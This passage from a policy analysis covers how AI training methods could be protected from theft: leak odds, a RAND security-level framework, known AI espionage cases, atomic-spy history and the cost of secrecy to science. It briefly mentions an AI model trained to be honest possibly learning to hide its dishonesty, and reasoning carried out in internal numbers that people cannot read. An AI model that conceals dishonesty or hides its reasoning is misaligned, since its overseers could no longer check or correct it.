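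The risk of a leak depends heavily on how many people know a method. Suppose that each of them has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of passing it on, deliberately or not, and that these chances are independent. If 5,000 people know it, roughly the technical staff that MIRI counted at the top companies, a leak within a year is more than 99% likely. If 50 people know it, the chance is about 5% in one year and 22% over five. This rate is only an illustration, but at any plausible rate, a secret shared by thousands of people will not last long.

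AI tools are probably making the problem worse. Andrew Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, warned a US congressional commission in April that companies are rewriting their institutional knowledge in forms that AI agents can read (Lohn 2026, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). Hackers could then copy some of the practical experience that used to exist only in engineers' heads, the know-how that limits on movement protect best. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that an internal coding assistant with access to everything may show a secret method to an employee not permitted to see it.

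### What RAND's experts thought of the threat

The RAND study, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published on 20 July 2026, adapts an earlier RAND framework for protecting model weights. Twenty experts contributed, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. The team also interviewed eight experts individually and searched the literature for real cases.

The experts judged which ways of obtaining an insight were feasible for attackers of different strengths, and how well defences could stop them. The team converted these yes-or-no judgements into five-point scores. When the attackers' and defenders' scores were far apart, the team made the proposed security level stricter or looser.

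The final list has 44 ways of obtaining an insight, 38 of which come from the study of weights. Most of the six new ones exist because people can talk about an insight or display it on a screen. The six include approaching former employees, drawing out a secret in conversation, and surveilling offices.

Participants consistently gave the highest priority to human intelligence, which means recruiting, pressuring or deceiving people who know the secret. They also worried about employees accidentally revealing something in casual conversation. They thought even amateurs could exploit several weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because these result from the company's own mistakes.

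### Five attackers and five levels of security

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five classes of attacker by the resources behind a single operation and match each with a security level that should usually stop it.

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Main change for researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Ordinary good security |
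| 2 | Opportunistic professional | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Teams share sensitive work only with those who need it |
| 3 | Crime syndicate, industrial spy or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee's own access | Formal compartments and monitoring |
| 4 | Leading state-backed group | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated networks and limits on private conduct |
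| 5 | Top state on a top-priority mission | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | All work on secret methods inside secure sites |

The study's central defence is compartmentalisation, which means limiting each person or system to the information the work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary company that has found how to train models with much less compute. A researcher who chooses training data needs to know how the savings depend on the data. With no compartments, a colleague posts the whole recipe in a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the other team's leader sends only a summary of what the researcher needs.

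At level 3, the company gives each compartment a codeword and a separate secrecy agreement, and it logs every transfer between compartments. Researchers may not use their own devices or removable storage. Software looks for unusual behaviour, and managers label documents by sensitivity. Staff would notice these rules, but companies that do defence work already follow similar ones.

At Level 4, researchers must report certain relationships, follow strict rules on international travel, and submit publications for review. They may work remotely only from approved places, and guards screen them when they leave secure areas. Two people must approve access to the most sensitive methods. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so a spy who takes over one compartment learns nothing about the others. In the example, the summary carries a hidden mark that would identify the recipient if the summary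 leaked.

At level 5, the researcher doesn't know who works on the recipe. Cleared staff prepare the summary inside a shielded building, and two people carry it out by hand. Nobody works remotely on secret methods or discusses them outside approved rooms. People in the most sensitive compartments work in no others and may have to live on site. Companies would need years to prepare and would probably need a government's help. Even then, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

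One of the level 5 rules restricts access to people cleared by a single national system and excludes routine sharing with foreign governments or foreign staff. This conflicts directly with an international agreement based on shared secrecy, because neither the United States nor China could follow the rule if they pooled their methods. Following it would also require the United States to exclude many of its own best researchers, unless it found another way to clear them.

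### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2, compartments, and the danger from insiders, but they disagreed about physical protection. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that shielded buildings and soundproofing were worth the money, while most from the intelligence world thought them essential against states. The disagreement may simply reflect the attacks each group had seen.

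They also argued about measures that would slow research. Few disputed that strong protection costs a lot or that states are hard to stop without it. They disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets justify the cost, which the study does not address. It does not estimate the harm from a theft or the value of any particular method, and it does not rank the measures within a level.

The levels rest on expert judgement, since nobody has tested them against real attackers. Only one participant is listed as specialising in AI research and one in AI safety, compared with four in security engineering and four in security leadership. This group is well placed to judge how spies work, but less so to judge how researchers would respond to the rules.

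### Known thefts and leaks at AI companies

The clearest proven theft is by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), the theft convictions stood, but Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government.

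On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The sanctions do not restore the espionage convictions.

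Ding copied the files over about a year, starting in May 2022, while in contact with one Chinese technology company and then founding another. The trial concerned 105 documents about how Google designs, builds and connects its AI chips. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* quotes a prosecutor as saying in closing arguments that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer. But The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the secrets to anybody. The case shows that an insider could take valuable know-how from a company with strong security, but not that a competitor or a state benefited.

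The case is also only loosely about efficiency know-how. Most of the material concerned building and running very large computing clusters, which would help a major power more than a state with a few hundred chips. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A professional intelligence service would presumably do better, and its successful thefts would be less likely to reach a courtroom.

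In a more recent case, the Justice Department announced on 13 October 2026 the arrest of an OpenAI employee on a charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* says prosecutors allege that the engineer hid a recorder in an executive meeting room to capture confidential talk about the company's technology. The trial is due to start on 20 January (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). If prosecutors prove the charge, the case will be an example of the internal surveillance that RAND added to its list for insights.

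Anthropic gave away some of its know-how by accident. On 31 March 2026 a security researcher noticed that a public release of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, included the agent's full source code, about 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) describes how people copied the code to several public repositories within hours. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said that nobody had breached its security. Days earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft announcement of its Mythos model.

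The leaked code exposed the software around the model, but not the model's weights. This software includes how the agent uses tools and carries out tasks, which SiliconANGLE (2026) lists among the core components. RAND's definition of algorithmic insights covers such software because it can make an existing model more capable. An outside state could adapt the design to an open-weight model without a large training run. The accident also exposed one of Anthropic's defences against distillation, which Lohn describes as a routine meant to spoil the training of models that copy the product.

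### What Soviet spies gained from the Manhattan Project

No publicly known case of AI espionage shows how much a state can gain from stolen methods. The best historical comparison is Soviet espionage against the American and British atomic bomb project, for which historians have had access to records from both sides.

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, joined the British project in 1941 and was soon in touch with Soviet intelligence. He worked on uranium enrichment in New York from late 1943 and moved to Los Alamos in August 1944 as part of the British mission. In June 1945, a month before the first nuclear test, he gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium until it starts a chain reaction. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist, had already reported on the same method, and David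 Greenglass, a machinist, supplied rough sketches of parts for the explosive system. Fuchs and Hall did not know about each other's spying, so Soviet officials could compare their reports to see whether either was false.

The first Soviet atomic bomb exploded on 29 August 1949 and closely copied the one the United States had dropped on Nagasaki. In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded that spies had saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. Some historians think the spies saved less time, because the pace of the project depended mostly on how quickly it could obtain uranium and produce plutonium.

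The lower estimates deserve to be taken seriously. The Soviet Union had very little uranium when the war ended. Its teams found more than 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in Germany in 1945, and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific leader, reportedly said that this alone saved about a year. Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who ran the project, feared that the intelligence might be a trick. Only a few scientists saw it, and they had their colleagues repeat much of the work. They could be confident from the stolen design that their approach would work, but the Soviets still had to build the reactors. By 1951 Soviet scientists had tested a design of their own that was lighter than their copy of the stolen one and about twice as powerful.

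In an AI agreement, chips would play much the same role as uranium. Saving one to two years would still matter, because if efficiency triples each year, that is a three- to ninefold gain. But the Soviet Union had excellent physicists and enormous resources, and a small state with the same documents would have gained far less.

The case also shows the limits of compartmentalisation. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted workers to know only what their own tasks required. Robert Oppenheimer, the director at Los Alamos, persuaded Groves to let scientists there discuss the work as a whole. Greenglass knew about certain parts and could pass on little else. Fuchs was a theorist who needed to understand the whole design, so compartments offered almost no protection against him. In an AI laboratory, the people who combine many techniques into a single training run would pose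 the same problem.

British officials cleared Klaus Fuchs despite reports of his communist links, and the Americans relied on that clearance. American codebreakers did not identify him as a spy until 1949, about eight years after he began spying. Parties that share secret methods would likewise depend on one another's vetting, and one party's careless vetting could expose the others' know-how.

### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the laboratories

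In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the atomic comparison to AI in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that the leading laboratories protected their secrets about as well as an ordinary start-up, although thousands of people had access to the most important secrets. He reasoned that if efficiency improved about threefold a year and American companies were years ahead, good security could be worth a 10- to 100-fold advantage in compute. In his view, the United States was accepting large costs to deny China chips while letting methods of similar value escape.

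Aschenbrenner thought companies could protect the secrets because probably only dozens of people at a company need the key details of any one breakthrough. The company could vet those people, separate them from others and monitor them closely. Trading firms already protect strategies that an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour. But Aschenbrenner expected companies facing a determined state to need government help, including security clearances and research in secure government-style facilities.

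Aschenbrenner answered the objection that this would slow American research by arguing that keeping 90% of the speed and the resulting lead was better than keeping full speed and losing every secret. One company would hesitate to accept a 10% slowdown alone, but all of them would benefit if everyone did. Even partly effective security can be worth the slowdown. At the threefold annual rate, two years of research at 90% speed produce a 7.2-fold gain instead of a ninefold one. The leaders still gain relative to their rival if the added security denies it techniques that together improve efficiency by a factor of more than about 1.25.

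The claim about dozens of people is the weak point. They may be the only ones who need the details, but Aschenbrenner conceded that more people would know the basic idea, and the RoseTTAFold team showed that a rival can get far with an outline. Securing the details delays such a rival but doesn't stop it.

Aschenbrenner also predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, or by mid-2026 at the latest. No public case confirms this. Chinese developers caught up quickly in reasoning models, but independent work, imitation and distillation can explain much of that. The lack of a known theft is weak evidence against the prediction, because the Soviet case took years to become known.

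### What companies have committed to

Some companies tightened their rules after 2024. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted which employees could learn about new algorithms and products. During work on o1, staff could discuss the project in shared offices only with colleagues admitted to it. OpenAI had also moved some technology to computers with no outside connection. These measures resemble parts of RAND's levels 3 and 4, but alone they aren't enough to reach either level.

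Public commitments have focused on model weights. The security standard Anthropic put into effect in May 2025 was meant to prevent the theft of weights, but did not claim to stop the most sophisticated state attackers. Google DeepMind's safety framework, revised that September, also set its security levels by how hard it should be to steal a model's weights. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but does not mention training methods. Lohn calls the security requirements in this law and New York's similar RAISE Act generic and abstract, and recommends specific federal standards.

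A company can reasonably protect its weights better than its methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that chooses level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights because it thinks spies are more interested in the weights. They think most frontier developers may already meet levels 1 and 2. But the parties to an agreement would also want methods protected when they have little commercial value left.

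The design of the agreement affects how hard protection would be. Under a research ban, companies could lock away their unpublished methods and give very few people access. They could not lock away what former employees remember, and RAND's experts considered former employees a risk that even weak attackers could exploit. Under shared secrecy, people would need the newest methods every day, so the parties would have to protect a working laboratory as well as an archive.

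### Who could use a stolen method

A stolen technique reduces the compute a state needs but does not supply any. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10²⁴ FLOP and spies steal a method that cuts this tenfold. A state that can supply 10²³ FLOP can now train the model, but one that can supply only 10²¹ is still short by a factor of 100. A state also needs engineers who can make the method work. Lohn makes the same point about the machines that print advanced chips, which are hard to build even from stolen designs and take decades of experience to keep running.

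A state's inability to use a method only partly protects the parties, because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe, that state could sell the method to one that can use it. Some methods for improving a finished model, or for running it on fewer chips, also need so little compute that a small team could use them on an open-weight model. If the parties can strongly protect only some of their know-how, these methods should take priority over those that help only in enormous training runs.

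Secrecy may also increase the incentive to steal. Lohn describes China's motives as mixed, since it blocks American AI services and wants its companies to use Chinese chips. But Lohn points out that because Anthropic did not offer its Mythos model for general use, China would have to steal the model to find out what it could do. An agreement that withheld more models and methods would create more such targets.

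If both the United States and China joined, the remaining states would include some with skilled hackers but few advanced chips, such as North Korea. Level 4 security might stop most of their operations, and they could often make only limited use of what they stole. If China stayed outside, the parties would face a state that could mount level 5 operations and had the chips and engineers to use what it stole. Because level 5 facilities and vetting take years to prepare, parties that began only when the agreement took effect would have much weaker protection for its first years.

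## What restriction costs the parties' own science

Restriction slows the people who work under strict security, and it also slows researchers who can no longer build on results because they never see them. Economists have measured such losses in several episodes when war, secrecy orders or political suspicion cut scientists off from one another's work. None of these episodes involved machine learning, so how the losses arose matters as much as their size.

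### How secrecy slows research

If two laboratories in the same coalition cannot see each other's results, both end up testing the same ideas, including the ones that fail. Some of this duplication is useful. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, a paper about government AI safety institutes, warns that groups that share too much may all follow the same approach, and says that several institutes should check some results.

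New methods often combine older ones from different places. The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, relied on attention, a technique that a group in Montreal had applied to translation three years earlier. The transformer also used residual connections, which make very deep networks trainable. Bucknall and colleagues recount that these came from Microsoft's research lab in China in 2015.

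The end of the Soviet Union let economists study what happens when hidden research is released. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, looked at theoretical mathematics after 1990. In the subfields where Soviet mathematicians had been strongest, other scholars cited Soviet work more and team sizes grew faster than elsewhere. But George Borjas and Kirk Doran found that American mathematicians whose subjects overlapped with Soviet ones became less productive, probably because they had more competitors for jobs and journal space.

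Errors last longer when fewer people can check a result. In 2020 OpenAI published a rule for dividing a training budget between model size and data. Under this rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed in 2022 that both should grow by about 3.2 times. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI reconstructed some of the Chinchilla data from a published graph and found a mistake in one of the paper's calculations. If DeepMind had kept its paper secret, its competitors might have wasted compute for longer, and Epoch AI could not have found the mistake.

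Students learn partly by reproducing recent papers and partly from people who know more than the papers contain. Secrecy leaves them with fewer papers to reproduce, and hostility between states also keeps away some of the people they would learn from. In The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), a computer science professor at an American public university says it has become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. Britta Glennon of the Wharton School told R&D World that, according to a large body of research, losing a collaborator permanently lowers a researcher's productivity.

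### The First World War

When war broke out in 1914, scientists in Germany and Austria-Hungary lost most of their contact with those in Britain and France, and later with those in the United States. Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies for years after the war. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) used this break to estimate the value of access to foreign research. They tracked 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914, using papers published in 160 leading journals from 1905 to 1930.

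The share of citations that went to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85%, but citations to the enemy's pre-war research did not fall in the same way. Scientists therefore seem to have been unaware of the newer work, since a political refusal to cite the enemy would have reduced citations to the older papers too.

To measure the effect on output, Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had depended on enemy research with fields that had not. Before the war, 32% of the leading research that American biochemists cited came from the other camp, mostly from Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. The estimates imply that after 1914 the biochemists' output fell by 33% relative to the biologists'. The output of scientists who had depended on the other camp's best work had still not recovered by 1930.

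Output fell most when scientists lost access to the best research. Scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1% of enemy papers saw their output fall about twice as much as those who had relied on the top 3%. Scientists of above-median productivity also lost 5 to 15 times as much output, in absolute terms, as those below the median.

The war could have reduced output in other ways. The results held when the team allowed for each country's deaths and for fighting on its territory, and when it left out chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons. These checks make the explanation plausible but cannot rule out every other effect of the war.

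### Patent secrecy in the Second World War

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies the secrecy that the US government imposed on its own inventors during World War II. The Patent Office ordered more than 11,000 patent applications into secrecy. At the peak, the orders covered over half of new applications in fields such as radar and cryptography. Officials lifted nearly all the orders together in November 1945, so an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months.

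Firms that received orders for a large share of their inventions became less likely to patent in the same field, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. The decline came mainly from small firms and from firms without a wartime government research contract. Some firms may have kept inventing without seeking patents. Gross thinks it more likely that they did less research, because a switch to trade secrets should have had a larger effect among large firms, which can rely on secrecy more easily, but the effect among them was smaller.

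Long secrecy also held back later inventions. Among firms without a government contract, secret patents from 1945, which were kept secret for less time, were nearly 15% more likely than those from 1940 to receive any later citation, after allowing for differences between fields and years. The gap appeared in patents that other inventors filed three or four years later and then faded, which suggests that secrecy delayed the use of the ideas but did not prevent it.

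Government contractors' patents showed no such loss. Contractors could get permission to disclose a secret invention to approved partners, which may be part of the reason. If so, parties could avoid some of the loss by sharing secret methods through a working channel.

The orders also seem to have kept the information secret. Technical words that first appeared in secret patents became much more common in books and other patents as soon as the orders ended.

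### The investigations of American life scientists

In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, began asking universities about scientists who had not disclosed foreign support. About 90% of the disclosed cases involved China. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 American life scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China with 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries.

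After 2018 the first group's biomedical publications fell by only 2.1% relative to the second group's, but citations to them fell by 10.1%. Citations are an imperfect measure, because a paper may lose citations just because its authors lost touch with Chinese colleagues who would have cited it. The pandemic also disrupted research in these years, although the decline had begun in 2019.

The disclosed cases involved only 214 scientists, so most of the loss must have come from people who were not under investigation. The team interviewed 12 scientists, who described lost grants, fewer students and collaborators from China, and reluctance to start joint projects. ABC 17 News reported that in a related survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, many had considered leaving the country or no longer applying for federal grants.

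### How far the evidence applies to machine learning

These percentages do not apply directly to AI. The scientists of 1914 lost journals that they had been reading freely. In machine learning, a few companies do much of the frontier work on training methods and already hide it from one another, so the parties' science already suffers part of the loss. Better protection for those companies' secrets would add fairly little to that loss. A rule that stopped universities and small companies from publishing would add much more, because they still share most of what they find.

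The war also cut both sides off from each other's research, whereas parties that withhold their own methods can still read what outside states publish, at least until those states retaliate.

Suppose the parties continued their research in secret, and secrecy cut their output by a third, as the war did for American biochemists. If the yearly gain in efficiency shrank in proportion, methods would improve about 2.1-fold a year (3 to the power of two-thirds) instead of threefold. After three years, the parties would have a ninefold gain instead of a 27-fold one. This calculation is rough, and the real loss would probably be much smaller, since the threefold rate already reflects some secrecy among companies.

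### What the parties receive from abroad

The harm from retaliation would depend on what the parties now learn from the states they exclude. For the United States, the important case is China.

*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) examined almost two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. American and Chinese researchers wrote more papers together over that period, but the number fell increasingly short of what each country's total international collaboration would predict. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 1.4 million publications to follow the trend to 2025, and found that international collaboration in AI peaked between 2017 and 2021 and then gave way to a "strategic bifurcation". According to The Wire China, US–Chinese partnership peaked in 2019.

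American and Chinese AI researchers still collaborate. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* looked at more than 5,000 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference and found that roughly 3% had authors in both countries. Alibaba's Qwen models appeared in 63 papers with American authors.

Co-authorship doesn't capture most of the knowledge that passes between the two countries, because a company can use a published method without working with its inventors. In 2025 Nvidia used DeepSeek's GRPO to train its largest Llama-Nemotron reasoning model. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, based the reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 on the same method. Delip Rao of the University of Pennsylvania told The Wire China that innovations from DeepSeek and Qwen had changed industry practices. Closed American companies rarely disclose which methods they use, so outsiders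 can't tell how much of their progress depends on Chinese work.

Restrictions can provoke quick retaliation. On 23 March 2026 NeurIPS, which a foundation in San Diego runs, published a rule that appeared to bar papers from any institution under American sanctions, including several Chinese AI companies. Four days later, the China Association for Science and Technology's *Statement* (2026) ended funding for Chinese scholars to attend that year's conference and announced that the association would no longer recognise NeurIPS papers. NeurIPS apologised and withdrew the rule, blaming a misunderstanding with its lawyers, but the association kept its boycott. China had presented more papers than the United States at the previous conference.

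The conference also lost help from outside China. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore whom the rule did not affect, refused to review papers for NeurIPS, according to The Transmitter. All this followed from a mistake that the organisers corrected within days. A deliberate and lasting restriction on know-how would probably provoke a stronger reaction.

### Safety research

The parties to an agreement on dangerous AI particularly want safety research, but some of it is also efficiency know-how. In 2022 OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method it had developed partly for safety, on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. People preferred that model's answers to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A rule against sharing methods that save compute would have covered this method.

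Tests of dangerous abilities raise a similar problem. Testers need techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and Thurnherr notes that these techniques could help somebody misuse the model. Leaked test results could also direct a hostile developer towards research it had not thought promising.

One reason to share safety methods anyway is that an accident in one country can harm the others. An outside state may train powerful models with or without the parties' help, and everyone is safer if it can control them. Bucknall and colleagues give a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The lock was simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapon.

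Secrecy also prevents outside scrutiny. If a company does not reveal how it trained a model to be honest, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the training worked or only taught the model to hide its dishonesty. Some efficiency methods also create new dangers. For example, a model can save compute by reasoning in internal numbers instead of words, but then people cannot read its reasoning. Safety researchers who do not know that a company uses such a method are unlikely to study its risks.

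The first argument for withholding is that human feedback makes a model more useful to whoever owns it, whereas the lock did not make the bomb more powerful. An outside state that cannot control its models may also hesitate to use them, and the parties' help would remove that reason for caution. In joint projects, a partner could also hide a backdoor in shared software.

Thurnherr sorts information by such risks. The British and American safety institutes would share evaluation standards and definitions of AI incidents by default. They would decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods and early safety results, and would keep algorithmic secrets and model weights from the wider network of institutes. An agreement could start from a similar list and add a measurement of how much compute each safety method saves.

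The parties could publish methods that save little compute. For a method that saves a lot, they could publish the danger it addresses and let reviewers from several parties examine the method in private. That would preserve some scrutiny, but states outside the agreement would learn of the danger without getting the method.

A broad barrier would also cut existing collaboration. Bucknall and colleagues found that since 2017 American researchers have written more AI safety papers with co-authors in China than with co-authors in any other country, although most American safety papers have no foreign author.

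### Who bears the cost

The largest AI companies would lose least from restriction. They have their own secret methods, enough chips to test new ideas, and staff who can work out much of what they cannot read. Gross points out that established firms may even gain from compulsory secrecy, because it prevents rivals from building on their work. A start-up with one good method would lose more, since it may need to show that method to investors and customers.

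Universities would find secrecy especially difficult because their students and young researchers need publications to get jobs. Researchers could move to unrestricted subjects, but evidence from American science suggests this would protect some much better than others. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, compared 6,926 scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues with 13,685 similar scientists who had worked only with colleagues from other countries. As tensions grew, the first group came to receive 17.5% less federal funding a year than the second. By the end of 2021, 8% of the first group had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the second.

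Many of these scientists changed topics. This helped senior scientists and those in less sensitive fields keep their funding, but it did not clearly protect younger scientists, those of Asian descent, or those in sensitive fields such as electronics hardware. These losses came from suspicion of contact with China, not from a ban on a subject, so they are only loosely comparable to the effects of a restriction on efficiency research. But such a restriction would also push people to change topics, and a doctoral student halfway through a thesis on training methods would have few good choices.

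Poorer parties might lose the most in proportion to what they have. Their researchers have few chips, so they may be unable to do a project at all without a method that halves the compute it needs. These states would also struggle to pay for the security that richer parties would probably demand before sharing secret methods with them.

If China stayed outside the agreement, some states would have to weaken a growing research relationship with it in order to join. Gallo and colleagues found that many countries, including Brazil, have drawn closer to China in AI research but not to the United States. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan have drawn closer to China while moving away from the United States. The parties could offer computing time or finished models to states that joined, but neither would teach those states' researchers to develop their own methods.

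### The defenders' reply

Defenders of restriction can answer that a narrow rule would leave most science unaffected. If it covered one AI paper in a hundred, biologists, economists and most computer scientists would hardly notice. The historical cases were much broader. The war separated whole countries, and the NIH investigations frightened people who had only worked with a Chinese colleague.

The reply is right about the number of papers but probably understates their value. A rule against sharing important efficiency methods would remove some of the most useful papers in the field, and Iaria and colleagues found that losing access to the very best work did the most damage. The effects of a narrow rule will also stay narrow only if scientists can tell beforehand what it covers, because researchers tend to avoid even permitted work when a rule's limits are unclear. A professor whose research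 is entirely public told The Wire China that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side".

Defenders can also say that the restriction is meant to slow efficiency research. This is a good answer under a research ban, because anyone who accepts that further progress in training methods is dangerous should not count its loss as a drawback. The ban would still have unwanted effects, such as higher electricity use, more expensive AI for medicine, and safety methods that nobody discovers. CSIS, a Washington think tank, similarly says that limits on Chinese access to American research may be desirable for security whatever their wider effects, but that policymakers should know what those effects are.

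The same answer does not work for shared secrecy, because anything that slows the parties' researchers also reduces their lead.

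## How much delay the measures could buy

Restricting know-how delays an outside state only if it slows the improvement of that state's methods. A short calculation gives some idea of how long the delay could be. It is an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody has measured several of its inputs.

### A model of the delay

Suppose an outside state wants to train a dangerous system. With the state's present methods, the system would need G times as much compute as the state can supply. Each year, better methods divide the compute needed by a, and new chips multiply the state's compute by h. The number of years until the state can train the system is

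t = ln G / ln(a × h)

A state with a 100-fold gap to close and a constant stock of chips (h = 1) needs 4.2 years if its methods improve threefold a year, the usual historical rate. It needs 6.6 years at twofold a year and 11.4 years at 1.5-fold. Measures that slowed its progress from threefold to 1.5-fold would therefore delay it by about seven years.

A thorough restriction buys far more delay than a partial one. Slowing the state's efficiency gains from 3-fold to 2.8-fold a year adds about three months, while slowing them from 1.5-fold to 1.3-fold adds more than six years. The size of the gap matters less, since a state with a gap of 1,000 needs only 50% longer to close it than a state with a gap of 100.

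Changes in hardware can matter as much as changes in methods. For a gap of 100, the model gives these times in years:

| Yearly change in the state's compute | Methods improve 3-fold | 2-fold | 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by a fifth (h = 0.8) | 5.3 | 9.8 | 25.3 |
| Constant (h = 1) | 4.2 | 6.6 | 11.4 |
| Grows by a fifth (h = 1.2) | 3.6 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| Grows by half (h = 1.5) | 3.1 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
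| Doubles (h = 2) | 2.6 | 3.3 | 4.2 |

If the state's compute grows by half each year, slowing its annual efficiency gains from threefold to 1.5-fold adds 2.6 years of delay, compared with seven if its compute stays constant. If its compute shrinks by a fifth each year, the same slowdown adds 20 years. Compute could shrink because MIRI expects chips outside the coalition to wear out faster than their owners can replace them. Secrecy and chip controls therefore work best together, and secrecy alone adds rather little delay.

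The model assumes a steady rate of progress, although a state with few chips cannot run many experiments, and its progress may slow as the easy efficiency gains run out. The model also leaves out the months a training run takes.

### What a leak costs

Under shared secrecy, a single leak can give the outside state the parties' whole lead in methods. If the parties' methods improve threefold a year and the outside state's improve 1.5-fold, the parties' lead is twofold after one year and eightfold after three. A complete leak at that point gives the outside state an eightfold gain that would have taken it about five years to achieve alone. In the example with a gap of 100 and constant chips, the state then reaches its target after 6.2 years instead of 11.4.

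A leak does the most damage 4.2 years after the agreement begins. By then the parties' methods are 100 times better than at the start, so a complete leak closes the whole gap at once. An earlier leak would close only part of the gap, and the outside state would have to wait longer for a later one.

If the chance of a complete leak is p each year, the average wait for the first one is 1/p years. That is 20 years at 5%, ten at 10% and five at 20%. These averages can be falsely reassuring, because at 10% a year the chance of a leak within 11 years is 69%. The state in the example reaches its target after about 8.7 years, averaged over all possible dates for a single leak. Further leaks would shorten this time, while a leak of only some of the methods would do less harm.

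A research ban largely removes this problem, because the stock of secrets stops growing. Suppose that when the ban begins, companies hold unpublished methods worth six months of progress at a threefold annual rate, a factor of 1.7. A complete leak saves the outside state about 1.4 years, whether it happens in the first year or the tenth. The saving is smaller if the state has already rediscovered some of the methods.

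A leak also saves more time for a state whose own progress is slow. An eightfold efficiency gain saves five years for a state that improves 1.5-fold a year, but less than two years for one that improves threefold a year. So the more the other measures slow a state's progress, the more delay the parties lose when a secret leaks.

### Lags observed so far

These delays are much longer than the lags between today's leading developers and their followers. Epoch AI measures the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer results, including some on cyberattacks. Two government bodies run their own tests: the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and the British AI Security Institute (AISI), in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading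 Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Follower | Measure | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models since 2023 | Capabilities Index | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, early 2026 | Capabilities Index | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General ability | About 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General ability | About 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 | AISI |
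| GLM-5.3, autumn 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

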